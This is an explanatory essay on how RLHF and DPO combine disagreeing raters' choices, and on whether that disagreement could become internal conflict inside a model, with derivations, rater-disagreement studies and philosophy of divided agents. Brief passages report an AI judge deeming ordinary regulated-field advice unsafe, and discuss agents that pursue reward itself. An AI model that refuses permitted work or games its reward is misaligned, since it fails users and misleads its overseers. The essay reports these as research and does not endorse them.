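# Whether disagreement among human raters becomes internal conflict in preference-trained models

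## How human raters' choices train a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which word, or piece of a word, should come next. It learns to do this in pre-training, by predicting the next word across a very large amount of text. A pre-trained model continues a text in the same style and with the same kind of content, even if the text is abusive or false, so developers train it further before releasing it to the public. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers that people have written. They then use preference training, in which people compare pairs of the model's answers and the model learns to produce more answers like the ones they chose. The best-known method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

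Raters often disagree, but their choices train a single model. Its behavior might settle somewhere between what the different groups want. It might follow the larger group, or follow one group in some contexts and the other elsewhere. The model might also end up with two incompatible dispositions active at once, which would count as internal conflict. Telling these outcomes apart requires knowing how training uses each rater's choice.

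### From a choice to a trained model

Developers ask raters to compare answers because few people can write the ideal reply to a delicate question, and qualities such as tone or safety have no single correct example, but most people can say which of two replies they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual sequence. A rater reads a prompt and two answers and says which is better, which produces a record called a pairwise comparison. Developers use thousands of these comparisons to fit a reward model, which can score any answer to any prompt. The reward model is commonly a language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that returns a single number.

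The link between scores and choices is an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the two answers, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater picks *y*₁ over *y*₂. The score of an answer is *r*(*x*, *y*), and the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by three points wins about 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer would not change these probabilities. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the choices that raters made are as probable as possible under this formula.

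Suppose that in 100 comparisons of the same two answers, A wins 70 times. The best-fitting lead for A's score over B's is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The lead is the same whether each of 100 people has a 70% chance of choosing A, or 70 people are certain A is better and 30 are certain B is. As Liu and colleagues point out, the standard formula implicitly treats all raters as having the same underlying preferences, expressed with some randomness. That describes the first group well, but it misrepresents the second as sharing a mild preference for A when every member has a firm preference for one answer.

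The next step changes the language model itself. Its policy, written π, is the probability it gives to each possible answer to each prompt. Developers look for the policy that does best on this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score (𝔼 denotes an average) of the policy's answers to prompts from a collection 𝒟. The second is a penalty for departing from the reference policy π_ref, which is the model before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The number β sets how heavily departures are penalized. Without the penalty, the policy could drift toward odd answers that the reward model was not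 trained on and scores too highly, or settle on a single answer to each prompt.

The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put at the center of their method:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy π* multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its score, then divides by Z(*x*) so that the probabilities add up to one. If one answer scores a point higher than another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by about 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The reward therefore dominates when β is small. Real training runs only approximate this solution.

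Direct preference optimization (DPO) expresses each answer's score in terms of the language model's own probabilities, so developers can fit the Bradley–Terry formula to the comparisons by adjusting the model directly. This removes the separate reward model but keeps the assumption that each answer has one score.

### Hidden context

Preference data records few of the reasons behind raters' choices. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. They imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of US aid for low-income students. Because the data doesn't include family income, the reward model learns that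 answers about the grant are worse, and the chatbot stops giving them. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but poorer students lose information they depend on.

Hidden context includes who the rater is and what instructions the rater was given. Raters picked the more helpful answer in one part of a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic and the more harmless answer in another. When developers merge the two parts, the combined data no longer shows which question each rater was answering. Circumstances such as the day of the week can also matter. A single person's judgment varies from one moment to the next, and the same mathematics can treat that variation as a hidden variable.

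Let *u*(*a*, *z*) be the value of answer *a* under hidden context *z*. The probability that *a* beats *b* in the data is the share of contexts in which *u*(*a*, *z*) exceeds *u*(*b*, *z*), with ties counting half. This share doesn't show which contexts favored *a* or by how much. A student who badly needs to hear about the grant and a student who finds it faintly tedious each contribute one vote. The scores fitted to these shares rank the answers by a voting rule called the Borda count.

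### How often raters disagree, and over what

Many datasets record only one verdict per pair, or only the majority verdict, so they can't be used to measure disagreement. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual verdicts from two datasets with several raters per pair. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two answers' scores is treated as the preference. Zhang and colleagues called a pair diverging if its raters disagreed about which answer was better, excluding pairs on which every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference. Diverging pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Agreement corrected for chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.27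 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

Developers commonly train on the majority verdict, which hides disagreement among raters. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues read small samples of diverging pairs by hand and noted every cause that seemed to apply. Length was the most common, in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other 53. Formatting was a cause in 20% and 32% of the samples, respectively, and differences in aesthetic taste, mainly in creative writing, in 14% and 22%. In about a fifth of each sample, the request was underspecified. One user had written "Pretend you are a postgresql server", and one answer was written as a database introducing itself, while the other showed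 a command prompt. Errors in the answers, which some raters may have missed or forgiven, were a cause in 14% and 24%. Raters also disagreed over refusals, including one case where a user asked for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. The percentages are rough because the samples were small, but it is fairly clear that most disagreements were about how the answers were written, and a minority were about what a model should be willing to do.

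Some apparent disagreement between raters arises because individual raters are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Leaving ties aside, we would expect 68% if people had a favorite in every pair and chose it 80% of the time. Two different people with identical preferences of that strength would also disagree on about a third of the pairs. Ten people judging answers to their own queries is limited evidence, but the result is roughly consistent with a 2025 finding from other language tasks, cited by Xu and Jurgens (2026) in *Beyond Consensus*, that annotators answered inconsistently about a quarter of the time.

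In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for the same thing in PRISM, an existing dataset in which people from many countries score chatbot answers from 0 to 100. They checked how often a rater's scores for two near-duplicate exchanges differed by at least 15 points. For the median rater, 56% of such pairs did. Across all raters' pairs combined, only 20% did, presumably because some consistent raters supplied many of the pairs, so the 56% figure should not be taken as the dataset's error rate. One person gave the same greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

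In PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings, the raters' inconsistency did not average out. The more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful than the less consistent half did, by 13 points on a 100-point scale. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. The majority verdict can therefore depend partly on raters who had no firm view.

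### Which disagreements are conflicts

A reward model receives the same kind of record whether a rater misread the task or objects to an answer on principle. The difference matters for whether disagreement among raters becomes conflict within the model. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) separates disagreement caused by operational failure, ambiguous rules and differing values, and reports possible examples of each in 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety.

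Some raters marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had said something vile, although the task was to judge the model's reply. Better instructions would remove this error. Other raters objected when the model changed the subject without refusing outright. The rules were unclear about whether deflection was good enough, so raters who disagreed may have been answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that the word "helpful" is similarly ambiguous, since one rater takes it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

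Differences in taste are a separate kind of disagreement. A rater who wants a 53-word answer about necklaces and one who wants 356 words can both be satisfied if each gets the answer they like. Their preferences conflict only because one policy has to serve both without knowing who is asking. When raters' values clash, by contrast, they disagree about what the model should do for everyone. In one of the conversations, a user insisted that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the model replied warmly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more inclined to accept it. Giving each group its preferred chatbot would not satisfy a rater who thinks no chatbot should go along with a false claim.

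The categories overlap because, as Oesterling and colleagues note, clarifying a vague rule often means deciding whose values it will express. Still, if length, format and vague requests account for most diverging pairs, then 39% is probably a large overestimate of how often raters are in conflict over values.

Whether disagreement among raters is a problem depends on what their labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for a label. It may extend the designers' own judgment to cases they have no time to decide. OpenAI wrote in a 2022 paper on its RLHF work that "we are aligning to our preferences", and it was reluctant to hire raters who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. If labels have this role, a rater who disagrees with the designers is mistaken by definition. A label may instead be evidence, either of a fact, such as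 whether an answer is true, or of what a community thinks. Anthropic's researchers wrote in the same year that they mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and hoped for the wisdom of the crowd. If the goal is to measure the crowd's opinion, a 70–30 split is part of the result, and recording only the majority's choice discards that information.

The third role is authority. Here the raters are entitled to decide how the system behaves, provided that they represent the public. Their disagreement is then a dispute rather than a mistake or a measurement, and the developer has to justify its method of combining their votes, as one would justify a voting rule. Coyne thinks that developers often confuse the three roles. When instructions ask for the "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answer, raters have to guess whether to apply the company's standard, the public's,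 or their own, and he suspects that this guessing accounts for some of the low agreement. If he is right, some of the disagreement in the data comes from how the instructions are written.

### AI judges and written principles

The process described above relies on human choices, but people increasingly share this work with language models, which are cheaper and faster. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic has used for its Claude models since 2023, a model compares answers using written principles. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to generate several kinds of training data, including "rankings of possible responses". *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes its own role in training as crucial. Anthropic therefore now uses a written text and an AI judge for work that human raters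 once did. It may still use human comparisons as well, and other companies may combine the two differently.

Some of the disagreement remains when language models replace the crowd of human raters. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models judge 50,013 pairs of answers. Two judges agreed on the winner 74% of the time on average, and on 23% of the pairs at least a third of the judges who reached a clear verdict took the minority side. The study also asked each judge to compare the answers on 87 separate qualities. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 86% of these narrower comparisons. In one case, 19 judges weighed the qualities of two home-workout plans differently and split 8 to 11 over which plan was better, although all 19 found plan B more specific and every judge with a stable opinion on insightfulness found plan A more insightful.

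Cao and colleagues estimated how much weight each judge gave to the various qualities, using different halves of the data. Each judge's weights were stable across the halves but differed from other judges' weights. Judges agreed less on some of the qualities that matter most, such as factual accuracy (64% between judges who chose different winners), so they did not perceive the qualities in entirely the same way. Seven human raters showed a similar pattern on 21 cases selected for controversy, with 58% agreement on the winner and 93% on the qualities. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that people too may often disagree more about priorities than about which qualities a text has.

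Judgments of safety vary in the same way. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, compared six AI judges and found that their ratings were fairly close on violent content but differed on advice in regulated fields such as finance. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated most of the advice unsafe because, in its judgment, a language model should not give such advice, while the others mostly rated it safe.

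A detailed rulebook doesn't end the disagreement either. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three AI judges OpenAI's full Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, and asked whether particular answers complied. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time. The prompts were unusually hard because the researchers designed them to set one legitimate value against another, such as when a user wants a punchy paragraph, without caveats, promising the board that a move to cloud computing will halve costs. Even so, much of the disagreement came from the judges interpreting the same principles differently. In some cases the principles contradicted one another.

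When a judge and a document of principles replace human raters, differences between people matter less in the labels and differences between principles matter more. Like differences between raters, these are hidden context whenever the reward model receives the verdict without the principle that decided it. The choice of judge also becomes important. A crowd split 70–30 over candor and kindness leaves evidence of both preferences in the data, but a single judge that reliably puts kindness first produces labels that look like consensus and represent only one side of the disagreement.

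## What would count as internal conflict

A user shows a chatbot her first poem, which is weak, and asks whether to send it to a magazine. One possible reply explains what is wrong with the poem and tells her to wait, while another praises it and urges her to send it. Suppose half of the raters who compared these replies firmly preferred the frank one, the other half just as firmly preferred the encouraging one, and the trained model now gives each reply about half the time. These frequencies don't show whether the raters' disagreement has become internal conflict in the model.

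Disagreement among raters has become internal conflict in a model if two incompatible dispositions are active in it at once and each would determine the output on its own. A disposition is a tendency to produce a certain kind of output in certain circumstances. It must have some basis in the model's computation, because an observer can always describe behavior as the product of some tendency. For example, a disposition to advise someone to send a poem now is incompatible with a disposition to advise her to hold it back, because no reply can give both pieces of advice.

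The definition doesn't require the model to feel torn, or even to choose. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, doubts that language models make choices at all. On this view, a model that recommends Lisbon over Barcelona has no holiday at stake and is imitating a decision-maker by predicting words. Even if Wang is right, a model can have one tendency to write "send it" and another to write "wait". A conflict between these tendencies would involve less than the conflict a person experiences.

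### Six states that resemble conflict

An indifferent model could also give each reply half the time. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish indifference from conflict by adding up the evidence for each option separately. They study people who judge by several priorities at once, and their running example is a runaway trolley. Someone deciding whether it should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich has almost no reason to prefer either outcome. Someone deciding between their mother and 1,000 strangers has strong reasons on both sides. In the simplest version of the model, priority *j* has weight ω_j and favors option *y* over option *y*′ by δ_j, which is negative if the priority favors *y*′. The evidence for *y* and for *y*′ is then

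$$s^+=\sum_j \omega_j\max(\delta_j,0),\qquad s^-=\sum_j \omega_j\max(-\delta_j,0)$$

If the total, *s*⁺ + *s*⁻, is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the total is above the threshold but the difference, *s*⁺ − *s*⁻, is small relative to the total, the person is in conflict.

Suppose candor and encouragement each have a weight of 0.5, and the frank reply to the poet is 0.8 better on candor while the encouraging reply is 0.8 better on encouragement. Each side scores 0.4, so the total is 0.8 and the difference is zero. For two replies that differ only by a comma, each side might score 0.01, so the difference is still zero but the total is only 0.02. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, so it predicts an even split in both cases. A researcher could look for the missing information in a language model by suppressing one tendency. If the model is in conflict over the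 poem, suppressing its tendency to encourage should make the frank reply nearly certain, whereas an indifferent model has no such tendency to suppress.

Philosophers use another test for indifference, which Wang applies to a case from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student must either join the Free French forces or stay with his elderly mother, and finds neither option better. If the two were equal, a slight improvement to one, such as contributing a little more to the war, would settle the choice. It doesn't, so the options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. The test is hard to apply to a model that picks replies at random according to their scores, because raising the frank reply's score by 0.1 would raise its share from 50% to about 52.5%, whatever caused the tie. Conflict also doesn't have to involve incommensurable options, since two strong and opposite tendencies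 can be so evenly matched that a slight change decides between them.

Uncertainty differs from conflict in that information can remove it. The model may waver between replies because it lacks information about how good the poem is or whether the user wants criticism. If she adds that three editors have rejected the poem and that she wants an honest opinion, an uncertain model should settle on the frank reply. A model in conflict could still have both tendencies once the facts were clear, as Sartre's student would even if he could foresee exactly what each choice would bring. A minority of philosophers hold that all such difficulty is ignorance of some kind. Engineers often measure a model's uncertainty by its entropy, or how evenly it spreads its probabilities. Wang points out that a 50–50 split has high entropy whether it comes from uncertainty, equality or incommensurability.

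Chance also plays a part, because language models usually draw each word at random from the probabilities they have computed. The draw can produce "send it" without any pull toward "wait", so any conflict has to lie in the computation that produced the probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats a model's probabilities as the choices of an agent with stable values and some random variation, and tests whether they fit that description. Its standard of completeness is that a model offered A and B puts all its probability on those two answers. A model that picks A or B with equal probability meets this standard perfectly, while one that sometimes declines to rank them falls short. This is a reasonable way to study preferences, but it can't show whether an even split hides a conflict.

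Training may also have turned the raters' dispute into a fixed tradeoff before the user typed anything. A model that always tells beginners, kindly, to revise the poem first may have a single disposition toward gentle criticism. Wang describes a self-driving car's planner, which scores each path on safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, and takes the path with the best total under weights that engineers chose in advance. On Wang's view, training a language model on several objectives, including by constitutional AI, settles the tradeoffs in much the same way.

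A tradeoff is the hardest of these states to tell from conflict, because suppressing one side changes the outcome in both cases. If engineers deleted the comfort term, the car would take a different path. But the planner compares the totals once, and nothing afterward pulls the car back toward the rejected path. In a conflict, we would expect the losing disposition to keep affecting the output. For example, a reply might start to encourage the poet and then break off to warn her.

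A model can be inconsistent between occasions without being in internal conflict. If it tells one poet to submit and the next to wait, it may have had only one disposition active each time. Some inconsistency is also only apparent. Flanigan and Si show that certain priorities concern a pattern of decisions and can't be applied to one case at a time. A rater who wants the chatbot to be equally frank with men and women can't judge the reply to one poet without knowing what it tells the others. That rater's choices may look erratic when a method treats each comparison separately, even if the rater's priority never changes.

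Finally, the model may only be describing other people's disagreement. Asked about the poem, it might write that some readers value candor and others kindness, and that it feels torn. It could have learned to write all of this from human text without having any conflict itself. A confident answer is no better evidence that conflict is absent. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), four models answered questions about preferences stated to them. When the statements left two options unranked, all four nearly always ranked them anyway by a lexicographic rule, under which the most important attribute decides and the others only break ties. They rarely said that this was an assumption. Two of the models, GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B, also made the opposite mistake, declaring options incomparable because they stopped searching before finding the chain of preferences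 that ranked them. The preferences were someone else's, but the results show that a model's verdict, or its refusal to give one, can come from a shortcut in its reasoning.

### Theories of the divided agent

The psychologist Neal Miller defined conflict in terms an experimenter could measure. In a chapter of Krech and Klein's *Theoretical Models and Personality Theory* (1952), he considers a hungry rat that has received both food and electric shocks at the end of an alley. His theory has five assumptions. The tendencies to approach the food and to avoid the shock both grow as the rat gets nearer, and avoidance grows faster. A stronger drive, such as greater hunger, strengthens the corresponding tendency at every distance. When two incompatible responses conflict, "the stronger one will occur".

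J. S. Brown had tested the first four assumptions one at a time in an earlier experiment. Brown trained some rats to run toward food and others to run away from a place where they had been shocked. Each rat wore a harness that recorded in grams how hard it pulled when stopped at a given point, and the pulls followed the predicted pattern. Miller could then predict that a rat with both kinds of training would go part of the way and stop, and it did.

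The stopping point matters because the net pull on the rat is zero wherever it stops, but the opposing pulls can be stronger at one point than at another. Suppose hunger pulls the rat forward with 60 − 0.2*d* grams at *d* centimeters from the food, and fear pulls it back with 100 − *d* grams. The rat stops at 50 centimeters, where each pull is 50 grams. If greater hunger raises the forward pull to 76 − 0.2*d*, the rat stops at 30 centimeters, where each pull is 70 grams. Miller used the same reasoning to explain why pushing a frightened patient toward a feared goal tends to increase the patient's fear, and why therapists do better to reduce the avoidance.

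A language model could satisfy Miller's conditions. Researchers could train one copy on the frank raters' choices and another on the encouraging raters' choices, measure how strongly each copy favors its own reply, and then train a third copy on both sets. But the signs of conflict might be harder to find than in rats. When an animal chooses between two attractive goals, a step toward one strengthens its pull and weakens the other's, so indecision should end quickly. The same may happen in writing, since once a reply begins "What a lovely poem", encouraging words become more likely, and any opposition may be over within the first few words. Miller didn't expect every competition between responses to produce hesitation. *Miller (1944) revisited* (Boyd, Robinson and Fetterman, 2011) reports three experiments, with 291 participants, that measured how long people took to move, to study whether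 conflicts between two things to avoid are harder to resolve than conflicts between two attractive ones.

People have desires, and they also have preferences about which of those desires should move them to act. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt reserved the term "ambivalence" for conflict among these higher-level preferences. A smoker who craves a cigarette but firmly wants not to act on the craving is struggling but not ambivalent. Frankfurt called the opposite of ambivalence wholeheartedness.

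By this standard, a model with opposing tendencies toward candor and encouragement would be ambivalent only if it also had opposing dispositions about which should prevail, and these affected its behavior. Writing in praise of candor isn't enough if it doesn't change how candid the model is. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a creature that has desires but doesn't care which of them prevails. A wanton's desires can still clash, and a language model could be in conflict in that way without being ambivalent. Rodogno's *Attachments and the moral psychology of internal conflicts* offers an alternative to Frankfurt's view, on which we can understand a person's conflict only by reference to their attachments. To apply that view to a language model, we would first have to ask whether it has attachments at all.

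A third tradition is about values that an agent has not ranked. Isaac Levi's *Hard Choices* (1986) gives the example of a debtor who can repay by check or in cash. The obligation to repay ranks both above not repaying, but it doesn't rank them against each other, even as equals. Levi rejects the assumption, made by many theories of decision, that an agent's values always fit into a single ranking. He argues that a rational act need only be "admissible", which roughly means that it is best under at least one of the rankings the agent has not ruled out.

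Methods that learn from pairs can therefore fail to rule out a reply that is never the best. Suppose the frank reply to the poet scores 10 for candor and 0 for encouragement, the encouraging reply scores the reverse, and a vague reply scores 3 for both. The vague reply is never the best, however we weight the two values, because one of the others always scores at least 5. But it beats the frank reply if candor has less than 30% of the weight, and it beats the encouraging reply if candor has more than 70%. An agent who has ruled out none of these weightings can't reject the vague reply by comparing it with just one of the others. Levi, in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, uses "second worst" options of this kind to argue that pairwise comparisons aren't always enough to evaluate a choice.

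A reward model can't be in the state Levi describes, since any two scores are either equal or unequal. A language model might behave as if it were in that state, by giving the frank or the encouraging reply and never the vague one. But a model that ranked the frank and encouraging replies equally, and above the vague one, would do the same. Levi's kind of conflict also doesn't require two active forces, since the debtor can leave the choice between check and cash open without feeling pulled either way.

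Some economists have treated a single person as a group of voters. *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954) argued that in many economic situations no utility scale represents people's actual preferences, even approximately. A utility scale requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, but a person who combines several criteria as if counting votes may not. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining several rankings of three or more options into one can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Economists usually apply this theorem to elections, but *Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker* (Steedman and Krause, 1986) applied it to an individual. Goethe's Faust, who complains of having two souls in his breast, would face the same problem if each soul ranked his options differently.

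Wang adopts a related idea from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare an ambivalent person to a jury whose members each hold one permissible ranking. Wang suggests building an AI agent the same way, from several reward models that weight its objectives slightly differently. The agent would have a preference if all the models ranked the options the same way, and would treat the choice as hard if their rankings differed.

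The voting theory would apply to a preference-trained model only if the model itself contained several rankings and some way of combining them. The raters cast votes of a kind that shaped the model, but they were outside it. Even a model that met this condition might not be in conflict in Miller's sense, because a committee with a fixed voting rule can reach its decision without any member resisting the result.

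### Five premises from disagreement to conflict

The argument that raters' disagreement becomes conflict within a model needs five premises, each of which could fail separately.

1. The raters' preferences conflict. Individual verdicts show how often raters disagree, but many disagreements come from errors, vague instructions or differences in taste. Better evidence would come from letting raters report indifference and conflict separately, as Flanigan and Si propose. In their simulations, such reports greatly reduced the number of questions needed to learn a person's priorities. Wang doubts that ordinary respondents could reliably tell incommensurable options from equal or uncertain ones.
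2. Training passes on dispositions toward what each group wants. The evidence would be a comparison between the reference policy, a copy trained on each group's choices alone, and a copy trained on both. If the copy trained on both never becomes more encouraging under any prompt, it has not learned what the encouraging raters wanted. If it was already as encouraging before preference training, the disposition came from somewhere else.
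3. The dispositions stay distinct in the model. Researchers could suppress the tendency to encourage and check whether the tendency to be frank survives. If both change together, training has probably merged them into something like a habit of gentle criticism.
4. The dispositions are sometimes active together. It isn't enough to find a separate internal signal for each, because one may always be silent when the other is present. Both signals have to appear in response to the same prompt, and suppressing either has to change the reply.
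5. Their opposition leaves a trace, such as wavering, delay or reversal, beyond what a weighted sum would produce. Without one, it would be hard to say why the model is in conflict and the self-driving car's planner is not.

If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33%.

Models that read both images and text can waver between answers in a way that resembles internal conflict. *When Modalities Conflict* (2025) gave such models a picture and a text that contradicted each other, and measured how far one answer was ahead of the other at each layer of processing. The leading answer switched significantly more often when the two sources were about equally hard to interpret than when one was much clearer. In one case, the two answers stayed nearly tied through the layers. This wavering came from contradictory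 inputs and was greatest when the model had least reason to trust one over the other, so it may be a sign of uncertainty. To count as evidence of conflict between values, it would have to persist when the facts were clear and only the priorities clashed.

Delay is difficult to observe in a single word, since a standard language model runs the same number of layers for every word. It could appear as longer written reasoning before an answer. Reversals in that reasoning are easier to see, and Anthropic has reported what it calls "answer thrashing." It has also reported scoring models for "internal conflict" in its audits, but the term may mean something different in an audit than in a theory.

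### Whether one reward leaves anything to conflict

The main objection to the argument is mathematical. A reward model gives every reply one number, so all replies fall into a single ordering. The training objective also has exactly one best policy. If the frank and encouraging replies have equal scores, that policy keeps the odds the reference policy gave them, so a model that favored encouragement by three to one before training would still do so afterward. The policy does not represent the raters' division into two groups. Wang argues more generally that a single reward function presupposes that any two options are comparable, so a problem it can solve is not a hard choice.

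*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) criticizes the idea that all goals reduce to one reward, but agrees that having many drives doesn't refute that idea. An animal can have separate needs for food, warmth and rest, and a fixed function can still combine them into one number. If the animal's priorities change with the situation, the description of the situation can include that change. The paper's objection is that certain drives have a form that no single reward can represent.

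The objection shows that neither the reward nor the ideal policy, considered as a list of probabilities, contains conflict, but it leaves open how a trained network arrives at those probabilities. A difference of zero can result from two strong influences that cancel or from no influence at all.

Training gives more influence to the computations that led to high-scoring replies, but it doesn't copy the reward into the model. Several different computations may qualify. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. The agent could earn the maximum reward by pursuing reward itself, or through a "kludge", a patchwork of narrower motivations in the right proportions, some of which might operate only in certain contexts. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral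 selection model* points out that each of these would produce the same behavior in training. The behavior therefore doesn't reveal which one the agent has.

Training may not usually leave a patchwork of narrow motivations. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that narrow motivations do badly in unfamiliar situations, so varied training should strengthen broader ones. But narrow habits are quicker to compute, and a few of them may be enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records a dispute about how often reward itself becomes the goal. The researcher Alex Turner held that this happens only under narrow conditions, and the writer Gwern replied that it happens with a broad range of algorithms. A model that pursued only reward would have a single goal, which would support the objection.

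Even if the patchwork view is correct, it shows only that a single reward doesn't rule out conflict, not that any model is in conflict. Motivations that operate in different contexts produce context-switching, and motivations that combine in fixed proportions produce a tradeoff, neither of which is internal conflict. The view also uses "motivation" as a term for predicting an AI's behavior, which doesn't imply separate mechanisms inside the AI.

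Internal conflict could also arise without disagreement among raters. Suppose all raters agree that a code review should point out every bug and that a reply to someone in mourning should be gentle. Training could strengthen a tendency toward bluntness in the first setting and a tendency toward comfort in the second. If a poet then asks for a review of a personal poem, her request resembles both settings, so both tendencies might become active at once. To attribute this conflict to rater disagreement, researchers would need to find less of it in a model trained on the same prompts with unanimous labels.

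## How a fitted reward combines raters who disagree

Fitting a reward model is like holding an election, because it combines many conflicting choices into a single ranking. Developers rarely choose the voting rule deliberately. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under idealized conditions, the rule is the Borda count. It can rank one answer first even when another would do people more good on average.

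### From win rates to a ranking

Take a single prompt with *n* possible answers. Let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the share of comparisons between *a* and *b* that *a* wins, and treat each answer as winning half the time against itself. The Borda count is the average of an answer's win rates:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b}p(a,b)$$

If the data are unlimited and raters compare every pair equally often, fitting the Bradley–Terry formula amounts to minimizing the following loss:

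$$L(r)=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{\{a,b\}}\Big[-p(a,b)\ln\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)-p(b,a)\ln\sigma\big(r(b)-r(a)\big)\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a r(a)^2$$

The bracketed expression is large when the scores give a low probability to a choice that raters often made. The last term, the regularizer, is a small penalty on large scores. Without it, the score of an answer that won every comparison would grow without limit.

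At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero. For the pair *a* and *b*, the derivative of the bracket with respect to *r*(*a*) is σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) − *p*(*a*, *b*), which is the predicted win rate minus the observed one. Adding up these differences over all of *a*'s opponents and including the regularizer gives

$$\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)=\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)+\lambda' r(a)$$

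where λ′ is λ times *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Apart from the regularizer, an answer's predicted win rates must have the same total as its observed ones. They don't have to match one by one.

The ranking follows from adding ½ to both sides, for the comparison of *a* with itself. The left side is then *n* times the Borda count, and the right side depends on *a* only through its score:

$$n\,\mathrm{BC}(a)=G\big(r(a)\big),\qquad G(t)=\lambda' t+\sum_{b}\sigma\big(t-r(b)\big)$$

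The function *G* is the same for every answer and rises with *t*, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score, and vice versa. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the condition that predicted wins equal observed wins to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments, published 23 years before Bradley and Terry's formula.

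An example that Siththaranjan and colleagues use in a proof shows the fit at work. Three groups of raters value three answers as follows.

| Group | Share of raters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If raters always pick the answer they value more, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. The Borda counts are 0.57 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.33 for C. Without a regularizer, the best fit puts B ahead of A by about 0.15 and ahead of C by about 1.17. It predicts that A beats B only 46% of the time and beats C 74% of the time. The first prediction is 14 points too low and the second is 14 points too high, so they add up to 120%, as the observed rates do.

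A has the highest expected utility, at 6, compared with 2.8 for B and 2 for C. It also wins a majority against each of the others. It still comes second because B does so well against C.

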